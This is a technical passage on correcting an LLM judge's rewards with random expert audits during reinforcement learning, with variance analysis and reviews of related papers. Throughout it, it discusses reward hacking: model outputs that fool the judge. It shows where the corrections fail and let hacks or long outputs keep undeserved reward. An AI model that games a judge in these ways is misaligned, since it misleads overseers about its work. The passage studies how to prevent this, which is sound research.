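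Their method uses a model that predicts human ratings, partly from the scores of a language model told to answer as a person of a certain age, race or education. It also gives each rating an estimated weight, which corrects for who and what entered the sample and for who dropped out. They tested the method on simulated data and on two semi-synthetic datasets built from real conversations, PRISM and DICES. For the PRISM test, GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings, on a scale of 1 to 100, and the researchers replaced the role-played scores with copies of these ratings that had a controlled error added. Averaging the altered ratings missed the true average by 10 points, the error the researchers had built in. Weighting alone missed it by 25.5 points, and the doubly robust estimate missed it by 0.46.

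The study also measured coverage, or how often a 95% confidence interval contains the true value. RePPI and PPI++ extend prediction-powered inference, and both assume a random sample.

| Method | Simulated data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, two separate models for the weights | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

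The methods in the last two rows use the same formula and differ only in how they estimate the weights. One method fits separate models of who enters the sample and who drops out, then divides one by the other. The other method learns the ratio in a single step. On DICES, this choice moved coverage from 32% to 86%, so badly estimated weights can still do a lot of harm despite double robustness. With a designed draw, the weights don't have to be estimated.

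Estimated weights have a deeper weakness too. Both ingredients rely on features that someone recorded, and both can fail together. Suppose half of the long outputs that the judge accepts are hacks. Experts finish 90% of the audits of correct ones but only 60% of the audits of hacks, and the developers' model of completion uses only length. It gives both kinds a completion rate of 75%. A judge retrained on the finished audits sees 60 hacks for every 90 correct outputs, so it learns to score long outputs at 0.6 when their true average is 0.5. With q = 0.075, the average rewards are

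hack: (1 − 0.06/0.075) × 0.6 = 0.12
correct output: 1 + (1 − 0.09/0.075) × (0.6 − 1) = 1.08

The average over both kinds is 0.6, the same as the judge's score. The correction therefore removes none of the excess reward for long outputs, and training will favour length. Guerdan and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the recorded features of raters and texts explain the relevant differences.

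### Reusing audits from an earlier model

Audits are expensive, so it is tempting to keep using them after the model has changed. Off-policy weights make this possible. For an old output y, let

w = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

be the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. An audit of that output then counts with weight w/p instead of 1/p. Since the judge is cheap, it can score fresh outputs from the current model, and the old outputs are needed only for the correction:

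gradient = average of J × s over fresh outputs + average of w × (Z/p)(T − J) × s over old outputs

As before, s is the gradient of the output's log-probability, here under the current model.

Suppose the old batch is the one in the running example, where the judge accepted 50 hacks and the expert audited about 5 of them. Suppose also that the current model writes each of these hacks twice as often, so w = 2. A fresh batch of 1,000 then contains 100 hacks, and the judge gives them 100 points too many. Each of the old audits contributes −1 × 2/0.1 = −20, so the five together contribute −100, which cancels the excess.

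The old audits can't correct the reward for a hack that the old model almost never wrote. The formula is still unbiased in theory, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability. But the correction depends on the old model writing the hack, which won't happen in any realistic number of samples, so in practice the hack keeps its reward.

Long outputs make the ratios unstable even when the models are similar. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the current model, w is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. Jiang and Li describe the same problem for sequences of decisions, where the variance of a weighted estimate easily grows exponentially with the number of steps. Capping the ratio limits the noise but brings back bias. With a cap of 1.5 in the example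 above, the five audits contribute −75 instead of −100, so a quarter of the judge's error remains.

A less obvious problem is that the old audits have usually helped to train the current model. Jiang and Li point out that the policy under evaluation must not depend on the samples in the estimate. Consider a single hack from the old batch, and suppose for simplicity that the whole corrected reward is reused, multiplied by w. If the expert audited the hack, training pushed its probability down, say to w = 0.2. If not, training pushed it up, say to w = 1.5. Its average contribution is

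0.1 × 0.2 × (−9) + 0.9 × 1.5 × 1 = 1.17

when it should be 0. The heavy penalty gets a small weight precisely because it has already worked, while the unearned reward gets a large one. To avoid this, developers can set aside a random share of the old outputs, along with their audits, and keep them out of every update that leads to the current model.

### Methods with similar names

Several other methods combine a prediction with a weighted correction. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on human comparisons of answers. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses human comparisons to correct an automated judge's comparisons, with two methods called DDPO and DIPO. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) evaluates medical treatment policies. The methods differ in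 what they predict and in what their weights correct for.

| Method | Prediction | What the weights correct for | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected reward | Judge's score | Which outputs the expert audits | Chosen before the draw |
| Xu and colleagues | Which of two answers people prefer | The trained model differs from the model that wrote the answers | Known or estimated |
| DDPO | Judge's choice between two answers | Different models wrote the human-labelled and the judge-labelled answers | Known or estimated |
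| DIPO | Judge's choice between two answers | The trained model differs from the model that wrote the human-labelled answers | Known or estimated |
| Guerdan and colleagues | Human rating | Unrepresentative raters and texts, and dropout | Estimated |
| Mandyam and colleagues | Outcome of a treatment | The new treatment policy differs from the old one | Assumed known |

Xu and colleagues tested double robustness on a task in which a model writes positive film reviews. They estimated how often people would prefer the trained model's reviews to the starting model's, using a sentiment classifier in place of people. The true figure was 68.1%. They made the prediction wrong by replacing it with random numbers, and the weights wrong by using the wrong model's probabilities. Over 500 simulations, the estimate was far off only when both were wrong, and in that case it hardly improved beyond 800 samples.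 Random numbers did little damage when the weights were correct, which fits the product formula, since a useless prediction adds noise but no bias when the weights are correct.

In training on a summarization task, their method won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o judged these comparisons. All the answers in the training data already had human labels, so the method has no rule for choosing which outputs an expert should check.

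DDPO is much closer to the corrected reward. It computes the training loss from the judge's labels on a large dataset, then corrects it with the difference between the human's and the judge's labels on a smaller one. If the same model wrote both sets of answers, the density ratio is 1 and only the residual correction remains. In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated a judge by flipping 40% of the human labels at random, then restored the true label on a random 20% of the pairs. They compared DDPO with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and on fully correct labels. The first three rows of the table use these random flips, while the last row uses a small language model as the judge and a larger one in place of the human.

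| Task | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The figures are win rates, and for summaries and dialogue they come from the lower of two sampling temperatures. In dialogue with random flips, DDPO closed 92% of the gap between training on the mixed labels and training on fully correct ones. With the weak model as judge, it closed only 60%, although the two models agreed on 62% of pairs, about as often as the flipped labels agreed with the true ones. The two dialogue experiments used different answers and evaluators, so their results are only roughly comparable. Still, the weak model is the more realistic test, because a real judge's mistakes, unlike random flips, depend on what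 the answers say.

During training, DIPO has the judge compare fresh answers from the model. It corrects the judge's verdicts using capped probability ratios and human labels on other answers. Its error bound contains a product of the judge's error and the error in the ratios. On film reviews, it won 87.4% of comparisons, against 79.9% for the same kind of training without the correction and 96.4% with fully correct labels. Its advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On summaries, it won 71.7%, below the 73.1% of a simpler offline method without the correction.

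In *CANDOR*, the extra labels are guesses about what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. Mandyam and colleagues asked whether to use these guesses in the prediction, the weighted correction or both. They proved that if the probability ratios are known, biased guesses leave the estimate unbiased when they only help fit the prediction, but generally bias it when they enter the weighted correction. Adding the guesses to the data as if they were real patients did even worse. In a small simulation, this gave a typical error of 0.317 even with perfect guesses, compared with 0.108 for ignoring them, because the extra cases changed the mix of patients.

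Their main test on real data used hospital records of potassium infusions. From 652 records of patients without kidney disease, they estimated how often the treatment policy for kidney patients would bring potassium into the normal range. OpenAI's o1 model supplied 100 guesses about other doses, and using them only in the prediction gave the lowest error of all the methods tested. They had to estimate the treatment probabilities, so the proof doesn't strictly cover this result. Their method protects against errors in the guesses and the reward model, but not in the ratios. *APRIL* (2025) develops the approach further with language models in place of expert annotators.

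The same rule applies to doubtful labels in an audit program. Suppose junior reviewers wrongly accept 30% of hacks. If their verdicts serve as T, hacks earn an average reward of 0.3, however many outputs the juniors check. If their verdicts on earlier batches are used only to train the judge, and reliable experts carry out the random audits, hacks still earn an average reward of 0.

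## How much variance the judge removes

When random audits are run properly, the judge affects only the noise in the reward. A good judge leaves small residuals, so an audit changes the reward very little, and the random choice of which outputs to audit matters less.

### The variance of a single reward

Pick one output at random from the batch, then draw whether the expert audits it. The corrected reward varies because outputs have different expert scores and because the audit may or may not happen. Take the audit first, with the output fixed. Z has variance p(1 − p), so Z/p has variance (1 − p)/p, and since R = J + (Z/p)(T − J),

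variance of R for a fixed output = ((1 − p)/p)(T − J)²

This is the *audit noise*. At p = 0.1, the factor (1 − p)/p is 9, so a hack has an audit noise of 9. Calculating it from the hack's two possible rewards, −9 and 1, also gives 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9. An output that the judge scores correctly has no audit noise.

Each output's reward averages T, so the differences between outputs add Var(T), and the total is

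Var(R) = Var(T) + ((1 − p)/p) × average of (T − J)²

In the running example, Var(T) is 0.25, and the judge is off by one point on one output in ten, so the mean squared residual is 0.1. The table compares the corrected reward with three alternatives. The weighted-audit reward is the corrected reward with J set to 0 for every output.

| Reward | Mean squared residual | Audit noise | Total variance |
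|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | – | 0 | 0.25 |
| Corrected reward with the judge | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| Corrected reward with a constant 0.5 as J | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Weighted-audit reward | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

(If p varies between outputs, the factor (1 − p)/p moves inside the average, so it pays to audit more often where large residuals are likely.)

Training depends on the noise in the gradient, which is related to the variance of the reward but not identical to it. Each reward multiplies its output's gradient s, so if the audits are drawn independently, the variance they add to the gradient of a batch of n outputs is the sum of ((1 − p)/p)(T − J)²|s|², divided by n². A judge that errs mainly on outputs with a large |s| therefore adds more noise than its mean squared residual suggests. The variance of the reward is still a useful proxy because computing it requires only the scores.

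### A constant as the fair comparison

Most of the roughly fourfold drop in variance, from 4.75 to 1.15, doesn't require a judge. Part of the weighted-audit reward's variance comes from where the expert's scale puts zero. If the expert gave 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 1 and 0, the variance would fall from 4.75 to 2.5, and the goal of training would stay the same because a constant shift cancels from the expected gradient. Setting J to a constant 0.5 has the same effect without changing the expert's scale.

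Using a constant as J also amounts to training only on the audited outputs with an ordinary baseline, which is what a developer without a judge would sensibly do. Suppose the software sets J to 0.5 and then subtracts a baseline of 0.5 from every reward. Unaudited outputs get an advantage of 0, correct audited ones get 5, and wrong audited ones get −5. The best constant is the average expert score, which brings the variance to Var(T)/p.

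The judge cuts the variance from 2.5 by a bit more than half. The corrected reward reaches a variance of 2.5 with an audit probability of 4.3%, so about 43 expert audits with the judge give the same variance as 100 without it.

A poor judge can leave more variance than the constant. If the judge is right on a fraction a of each class, its mean squared residual is 1 − a, and the constant's is 0.25, so the judge helps only if it is right more than 75% of the time. At 70%, the variance is 0.25 + 9 × 0.3 = 2.95. This judge's scores are still informative, since it accepts 70% of the correct outputs and only 30% of the wrong ones. But it gives scores of 0 and 1 when its accuracy supports only 0.3 and 0.7, and the squared residual heavily penalizes this overconfidence.

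An offset in the judge's scores can cancel the benefit of a perfect ranking. If the judge scores correct outputs 1.5 and wrong ones 0.5, every residual is −0.5 and the variance is 2.5, the same as with no judge. Both faults are easy to repair.

### Rescaling the judge's score

Replace J in the corrected reward with a prediction m that centres the judge's score and multiplies it by a coefficient β:

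m = average of T + β(J − average of J)

The reward m + (Z/p)(T − m) is unbiased for any β fixed before the draw. Its mean squared residual is

average of (T − m)² = Var(T) − 2β Cov(T, J) + β² Var(J)

This is smallest at β = Cov(T, J)/Var(J), the slope of an ordinary regression of the expert's score on the judge's. Let r be the correlation between the two scores. The smallest value is then Var(T)(1 − r²), and the variance of the reward is

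Var(R) = Var(T) × [1 + ((1 − p)/p)(1 − r²)]

In the running example, Var(J) is 0.25 and the covariance is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, so both r and β are 0.8. The prediction m is 0.9 for an accepted output and 0.1 for a rejected one, which match the shares of correct outputs in those two groups. The variance drops from 1.15 to 0.25 × (1 + 9 × 0.36) = 1.06. A hack now gets a reward of 0.9 if it isn't audited and −8.1 if it is, so its average reward is still 0.

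| Judge right on (each class) | r | Variance, raw score | Variance, best coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4.75 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 2.95 | 2.14 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.94 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With the best coefficient, a judge can't do worse than the constant, because setting β = 0 gives the constant. The gain over using the raw score is small for a good judge and large for a poor one.

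The advantage of the best coefficient over the raw score also grows as the model improves. Suppose training has raised the share of correct outputs to 95%, while the judge is still right on 90% of each class. It now rejects 140 outputs in a thousand, and 95 of those are correct. The raw score still has a mean squared residual of 0.1, so its variance is about 0.95. Replacing the score with a constant of 0.95 gives a variance of only 0.475. Using the raw score therefore doubles the variance, whereas it halved it at the start of training, although the judge's error rates haven't changed. With the best coefficient, which has dropped to 0.32, the variance is 0.37. It therefore makes sense to re-estimate the coefficient and both averages during training, using audits from earlier batches so that the reward stays unbiased.

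### More judged outputs, the same number of audits

The judge is cheap, so a developer could generate and judge ten times as many outputs without paying for more audits. Let n be the number of outputs and k the expected number of audits, so that p = k/n. Dividing the last formula by n gives the variance of the average reward over the batch:

Var(T) × [(1 − r²)/k + r²/n]

The first term comes from the part of the expert's score that the judge can't predict, which only audits reveal. The second comes from the part the judge can predict, and it averages out over all n outputs. However large n is, the variance never falls below Var(T)(1 − r²)/k.

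| Outputs judged | Audits | Variance of the average, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2.50 |
| 200 | 100 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.61 |

Moving from 1,000 to 10,000 judged outputs reduces the variance by 14%. Doubling the audits reduces it by 42%.

Frankel and colleagues prove the same result for gradients. Their exact formula has the same two terms, with the correlation taken between the gradients computed from human and from automated labels. The floor disappears only if the two gradients vary in exact proportion. They point out that this is a much stronger condition than agreement on most labels. Every unbiased estimate in the family they study is subject to this floor, so going below it means accepting some bias.

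### Why the judge's score is not an ordinary baseline

The judge's score is a *control variate*. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity g, one can average g − f instead, where f is another quantity whose average is known to be zero. Subtracting f doesn't change the expected result, and if f rises and falls with g, much of the noise cancels. *Action-Dependent Control Variates for Policy Optimization via Stein's Identity* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition and applies the idea to reinforcement learning. Ordinary baselines are also control variates, since they are the same for every output to a prompt and their effect cancels on average.

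The judge's score differs between outputs to the same prompt, so subtracting it also removes part of what the model should learn. If the software trained on (Z/p)(T − J) alone, correct outputs in the running example would average 0.1 and wrong ones −0.1, a gap of 0.2 instead of 1. The missing 0.8 is the gap between the judge's average scores for correct and wrong outputs, and adding J in the corrected reward restores it. The software has to add J for audited outputs too, because adding it only for unaudited ones would give a gap of 0.92.

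Researchers in robotics and game-playing faced the same requirement years earlier. *Q-Prop* (Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2016) trained a *critic*, a network that predicts how much reward will follow an action. It subtracted a simplified version of the critic's prediction from the observed reward and added the prediction's own gradient back. The simplified version was linear in the action, so that gradient could be calculated exactly instead of estimated from samples. *Q-Prop* also put an adjustable coefficient on the prediction and derived the coefficient's effect on the variance, using the advantage's variance as a stand-in for the gradient's. The result has the same form as above, with a covariance term that lowers the variance and a squared term that raises it. On simulated robots, the method learned from fewer samples than TRPO, the standard algorithm it built on.

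Two years later Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, found a different reason for this success. The code for Q-Prop divided the difference between the observed reward and the prediction by its standard deviation, but didn't scale the term that added the prediction back, which biased the gradient. Once both terms had the same scaling, the method did no better than TRPO on the robot tasks, so the gains had come from accepting bias to reduce variance. Software for the corrected reward could contain the same mistake. If it halved the correction (Z/p)(T − J) but not J, a hack would receive an average reward of 0.5 instead of 0.

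Tucker and colleagues also re-examined the 2017 paper by Liu, Feng and colleagues, which reported large drops in variance, some of six orders of magnitude. The comparison method in that paper had no separate baseline and relied on a poorly fitted estimate of future reward. When Tucker and colleagues added an ordinary baseline, it reduced the variance by a similar amount. Comparing a judge with the weighted-audit reward instead of a constant would exaggerate the judge's benefit in the same way.

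Work by Tucker and colleagues raises the question of whether a judge can help. They split the variance of the gradient into three parts, from the situations the model faces, the actions it chooses, and what happens afterwards. A baseline that depends on the action can reduce only the second part. On their tasks that part was often small, and learned baselines failed to reduce it further.

In audited training, the three parts of the variance come from the prompts, the outputs and the audits. The judge reduces the third part, which makes up 0.9 of the 1.15 in the running example. The corrected reward subtracts J only on audited outputs, with the same weight 1/p as the expert's score, so the noise in the two terms cancels. Subtracting J from the weighted-audit reward of every output, as Q-Prop does with its critic, would leave the audit noise unchanged. The negative results for robots therefore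 don't carry over to audited training.

*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) studies a closer parallel, in which a robot can practise a little on real hardware or in an accurate simulator, and a great deal in a crude simulator. The method estimates the gradient from the few accurate runs. It pairs each of these with a crude run that starts in the same state and uses closely related random choices, then corrects the estimate with many further crude runs. The accurate runs correspond to the expert's scores and the crude runs to the judge's.

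When the two simulators differed only mildly, the method substantially reduced the variance compared with a standard baseline. In tests with 20 random seeds per setting, it was also the only method compared that consistently beat training on the accurate runs alone, as long as the crude data weren't harmful and the simulators differed at most moderately. When the crude data were harmful, it lost less than the other methods did.

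In another experiment, the crude simulator's reward was the negative of the true one, and the method could still work. This is possible because the variance formula contains r², so a judge with a correlation of −0.8 removes as much variance as one with 0.8, provided the coefficient can be negative.

### Prediction-powered training with separate batches

Prediction-powered inference usually works with two separate sets of data: a small one that both people and a model have labelled, and a large one that only the model has labelled. Several groups have turned it into a training method. At each step the software computes three average gradients: G_T from the human labels on the small set, G_J from the model's labels on the same small set, and U_J from the model's labels on the large set. It then combines them:

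gradient = G_T + λ(U_J − G_J)

The bracket averages zero because both sets are random samples from the same source, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. With λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the model's labels, and with λ = 1 it is plain prediction-powered inference.

When the software picks 100 of the 1,000 outputs at random for audit, λ = 0.9 gives exactly the gradient of the corrected reward. In general, the matching λ is the unaudited share of the outputs. According to Frankel and colleagues, *doubly robust self-training*, a 2023 method by Zhu and colleagues, uses the same weight. Plain prediction-powered inference is slightly noisier because it leaves the audited outputs out of the judge's average. For the average score in the running example, its variance is 1.28 thousandths, compared with 1.15 for the corrected reward. The best λ is 0.72, the coefficient of 0.8 times 0.9, and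 it lowers the variance to 1.06 thousandths.

The best λ depends on the judge's quality, which nobody knows in advance, so Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues adjust λ during training in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025). After each step, their method, PP-SSL, moves λ in the direction that would have made the latest gradient estimate shorter. Every λ gives the same gradient on average, so a shorter estimate means less noise. They prove that training converges at essentially the same rate as with the best fixed λ, apart from an extra term that shrinks faster than the other terms.

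They tested PP-SSL on data where the labelling model was good on one group and poor on another. In one experiment, a network learned to estimate people's ages from photographs, using about 700 human labels and 16,500 automated ones. The automated labels came from a model that had seen few people under 30. Training on all the labels as if they were equally reliable gave larger errors than using the 700 human labels alone. The correction made the errors smaller than with the human labels alone, and adjusting λ during training reduced them further. On a dataset of house prices, though, adjusting λ was no better than choosing it beforehand.

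PPI-SVRG (Ao et al., 2026) combines the correction with stochastic variance reduction, an older optimization technique that uses an earlier gradient as a control variate.

Shoham and colleagues assume that the labelling model doesn't change and that both sets come from the same distribution. In reinforcement learning, the outputs of the model being trained change at every step, but a fresh random audit of each batch satisfies the second assumption.

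### Measured savings and a theoretical limit

The most striking savings come from evaluation, where the goal is to estimate a system's average score. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared five systems on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 served as the expert and cost 16 times as much as the judge. Their method uses a small expert-scored sample to learn how the judge's scores map to expert scores, then applies that mapping to all the judge's scores. With expert scores for 5% of the prompts, it ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. Its average accuracy across all the settings they tried was 94%.

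Prices alone can account for the factor of 14. Judging five answers per prompt costs 5 units, and expert scores for 5% of one system's answers add 0.8. Having the expert score every answer would cost 80, or 13.8 times as much. The factor therefore comes from comparing the method with a full audit. It shows that a full audit was more than the task required, but not that one audit with a judge is worth 14 audits without one.

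In the same study, 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. One of the five systems was deliberately unhelpful, and its translated scores were 0.31 too high. A small expert check of that system's answers revealed the error.

How much is an audit worth, then? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, measure this as the factor by which a judge multiplies the effective number of expert labels. They prove that for yes-or-no scores and a uniform random sample, no unbiased method can push the factor above

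1/(1 − r²)

In the running example, the limit is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. This is also the variance with 100 audits and no judge (2.5 thousandths) divided by the floor (0.9 thousandths).

Their best-known result is a limit of 2, which holds when the judge agrees with the expert at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Under that condition, r² can't exceed 0.5. The condition is meant for new models that may be better than any available judge, on tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. The running example doesn't meet it at first, because the judge agrees with the expert on 90% of outputs and the model is right on only 50%. Once training has raised the share of correct outputs to 95%, the condition holds, but r² is then about 0.25, so the limit drops to 1.3. A judge with fixed error rates saves the most expert time early in training.

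High agreement with the expert doesn't guarantee that a judge removes much variance. If 95% of outputs are correct and a judge accepts a random 95% of all outputs, it agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time. But its verdicts have zero correlation with the expert's, so it removes no variance. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can be this useless at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%.

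They also calculated the limit from real scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it stayed below 2 for every model except Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than its judges. It was often well below 2 even when the judge was the stronger model. On MT-Bench, where people compare chatbot answers, the limit with GPT-4 as the judge came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the limit every time. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the limit rose slightly above 2 for a model that was 5% less accurate than the judge. In the earlier applications of prediction-powered inference that they review, the gain was rarely above 50% and always below 100%.

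These limits apply to estimating an average score, but a gradient is also an average, and the floor that Frankel and colleagues derive has the same form. The judge can help more when checking the work is much easier than doing it. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε, which is 20 for a judge with a tenth of the model's error rate.

### Correlation within a prompt

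A value of r calculated over a whole dataset can be misleading for training, because GRPO compares each output only with others for the same prompt. If a judge's scores reflect which prompts are easy but don't distinguish good answers from bad ones to the same prompt, they may correlate well with the expert's scores and still provide no useful training signal.

In a variant of the running example, half the prompts are easy, with 90% correct outputs, and half are hard, with 10%. The judge accepts every output for an easy prompt and rejects every output for a hard one. It is right on 450 of the 500 correct outputs and 450 of the 500 wrong ones, so r is 0.8 and the variances are 1.15 and 1.06, as before. But the judge gives all outputs for the same prompt the same score, so training on its scores alone gives every output an advantage of zero, and the model can learn only from the audits.

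Even this judge leaves less audit noise than a single constant. Suppose an expert audits one output in a group of four correct ones. If J is a constant 0.5, the rewards are 5.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so training strongly favors the audited output although all four are correct. With a judge that accepts all four, the rewards are equal. However, a separate constant for each prompt, 0.9 for easy prompts and 0.1 for hard ones, would do as well as the judge with the best coefficient. If earlier audits provide such averages, the judge can remove further noise only through its correlation within prompts.

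This correlation can be much lower than the overall one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores released with the data, but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's. According to the formula, a correlation of 0.47 removes 22% of the audit noise left after subtracting a single constant, while a correlation of 0.27 removes only 7% of the noise left after subtracting a separate constant for each prompt.

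The study's task was to pick the best of the four answers. The judge's favourite captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. It was the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. Landesberg didn't train a model on these scores, so the consequences for training are an inference from how GRPO computes advantages. Most of the answers also came from different models or system prompts, and several attempts by one model may be harder to tell apart.

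Ties explain part of the weakness. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores on its 0-to-100 scale, and two comparable answers to the same prompt got the same score 66.5% of the time. When Landesberg asked it directly which of two answers was better, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% on a set of 7,000 pairs, and the captured improvement rose from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the choice easier. The gains were less consistent in stricter tests with four answers.

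## Choosing which outputs to audit

A uniform audit mostly checks outputs that the judge has scored correctly. In the running example, about 90 of the 100 audits find nothing to correct. If the judge is more likely to score some outputs wrongly, it makes sense to audit those more often.

The corrected reward allows the audit probability p to vary between outputs, as long as p is always above zero and the software logs it before the random draw that decides whether to audit. The probability can depend on the output itself, the judge's stated confidence, the other answers in the group and the results of all earlier audits.

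### The square-root rule

Let q be the expected squared residual of an output, given everything known about it before the audit draw. When scores are 0 or 1, q is the chance that the judge is wrong. An output audited with probability p has expected audit noise q(1/p − 1), so the best probabilities minimize the average of q/p while keeping the average of p within the budget b.

Raising p slightly for one output reduces its noise at a rate of q/p². If this rate were higher for some outputs than for others, shifting audits toward them would lower the total noise. At the best allocation, q/p² is therefore the same for every output, which means that p is proportional to the square root of q:

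p = b × √q / (average of √q)

If the formula gives some outputs a probability above 1, the software selects all of them for audit and uses the same formula to divide the remaining budget among the rest.

Suppose the judge in the running example is sure of 800 outputs and wrong about 5% of them, and unsure of the other 200 and wrong about 30%. That makes 40 + 60 = 100 errors, as before. The square roots of 0.05 and 0.3 are 0.224 and 0.548, and their average over the batch is 0.288. With a budget of 10%, the sure outputs get a probability of 7.8% and the unsure ones 19%. The audit noise is

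0.288²/0.1 − 0.1 = 0.73

compared with 0.90 for a uniform audit. A uniform audit would need about 120 checks to match these 100.

Auditing in proportion to the error rate, with probabilities of 5% and 30%, gives an audit noise of 0.90, the same as a uniform audit. The expert would find 20 errors per batch, twice as many as in a uniform audit, but the errors found among the sure outputs would carry a weight of 20 instead of 10. The noise is the same whenever p is proportional to q, because the ratio q/p is then constant and its average equals that of a uniform audit.

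Two adjustments follow from the same argument. If some audits take longer than others, p should be proportional to √(q/t), where t is the time an audit takes. For example, if unsure outputs take the expert twice as long, their audit probability should be 1.7 times that of the sure ones instead of 2.4 times. To reduce noise in the gradient, √q should be multiplied by the length of the output's gradient s, since an error matters more when the output moves the parameters further. Similar reasoning can favour auditing groups with few passes first.

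### Savings from targeted labels

In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) derive the square-root rule for estimating averages and extend it to regressions. Their estimate of an average is the mean of the corrected rewards, with a model's predictions in place of the judge's scores. To approximate q, they either use the model's own confidence or train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors.

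Compared with a uniform sample that used the same predictions, the targeted method needed about 25% fewer survey answers to estimate, with equally narrow confidence intervals, how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election. It needed over 60% fewer to estimate how income changes with age in census data. The reduction was probably larger for income because predictions can be very far off for a few people, whereas a yes-or-no prediction can be off by at most one.

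For yes-or-no questions, Zrnic and Candès start from the model's stated chance of being wrong, without taking its square root. In the running example, that rule alone would gain nothing over a uniform audit, but they mix it with a uniform rule. A half-and-half mix gives audit probabilities of 7.5% and 20%, almost the same as the best ones, and the audit noise is again 0.73.

The method can also update its predictions and its audit rule as labels come in, as it would in training. When the starting model had seen only 10 labelled examples, using its confidence to choose what to label did worse than uniform sampling. With the model retrained after every 100 new labels, the method needed 30 to 35% fewer labels than uniform sampling.

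### Overconfidence and the minimum probability

A model trained on 10 examples can't reliably predict where its own errors are likely. An overconfident judge causes the same problem. Suppose the judge's stated confidence implies an error rate of 0.1% on the outputs it grades with high confidence, when the true rate is still 5%. The square-root rule then gives those outputs an audit probability of only 2.3%, compared with 41% for the outputs graded with low confidence.

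The reward is still unbiased because the software divides by the probabilities it actually used. But a hack that the judge was sure was good gets a reward of about −42 when the expert audits it. In about two batches out of five, the expert finds none of the 40 errors among the outputs the judge was sure about. In the other batches, one or more outputs get a very large reward or penalty. The audit noise rises to 1.75, nearly twice that of a uniform audit.

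| Audit rule | p, sure outputs | p, unsure outputs | Audit noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Proportional to the error rate | 5% | 30% | 0.90 |
| Square-root rule | 7.8% | 19.0% | 0.73 |
| Square-root rule, overconfident judge | 2.3% | 40.6% | 1.75 |
| Overconfident rule, mixed half and half with uniform | 6.2% | 25.3% | 0.79 |

In the last row, a minimum audit probability limits the damage from misleading confidence scores. Half of the budget goes to a uniform audit, so every output has at least a 5% chance of being checked and no correction has a weight above 20. With the judge's overall error rate at 10%, the audit noise can't exceed 1.9, however misleading the scores are. If the scores are accurate, the same mix raises the noise only from 0.73 to 0.76.

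*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) tested the problem using GPT-4o's labels for the political leaning of news articles, the politeness of online requests and misinformation in headlines, along with its stated confidence in each label. Choosing texts for human labelling in proportion to the model's stated uncertainty often made the estimates very noisy, because the model was overconfident and some texts had a tiny chance of being chosen. The paper's method uses labelled data to estimate how far to move toward uniform sampling, and moves further when that estimate is unreliable. Across the three tasks, it was essentially never worse than uniform or fully targeted sampling.

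One recommendation is to mix the two rules by multiplying powers of their probabilities instead of averaging them. This could work well for yes-or-no verdicts because an equal mix of a uniform rule and one proportional to the error rate is then proportional to the square root of the error rate, which is the best rule if the confidence scores are accurate.

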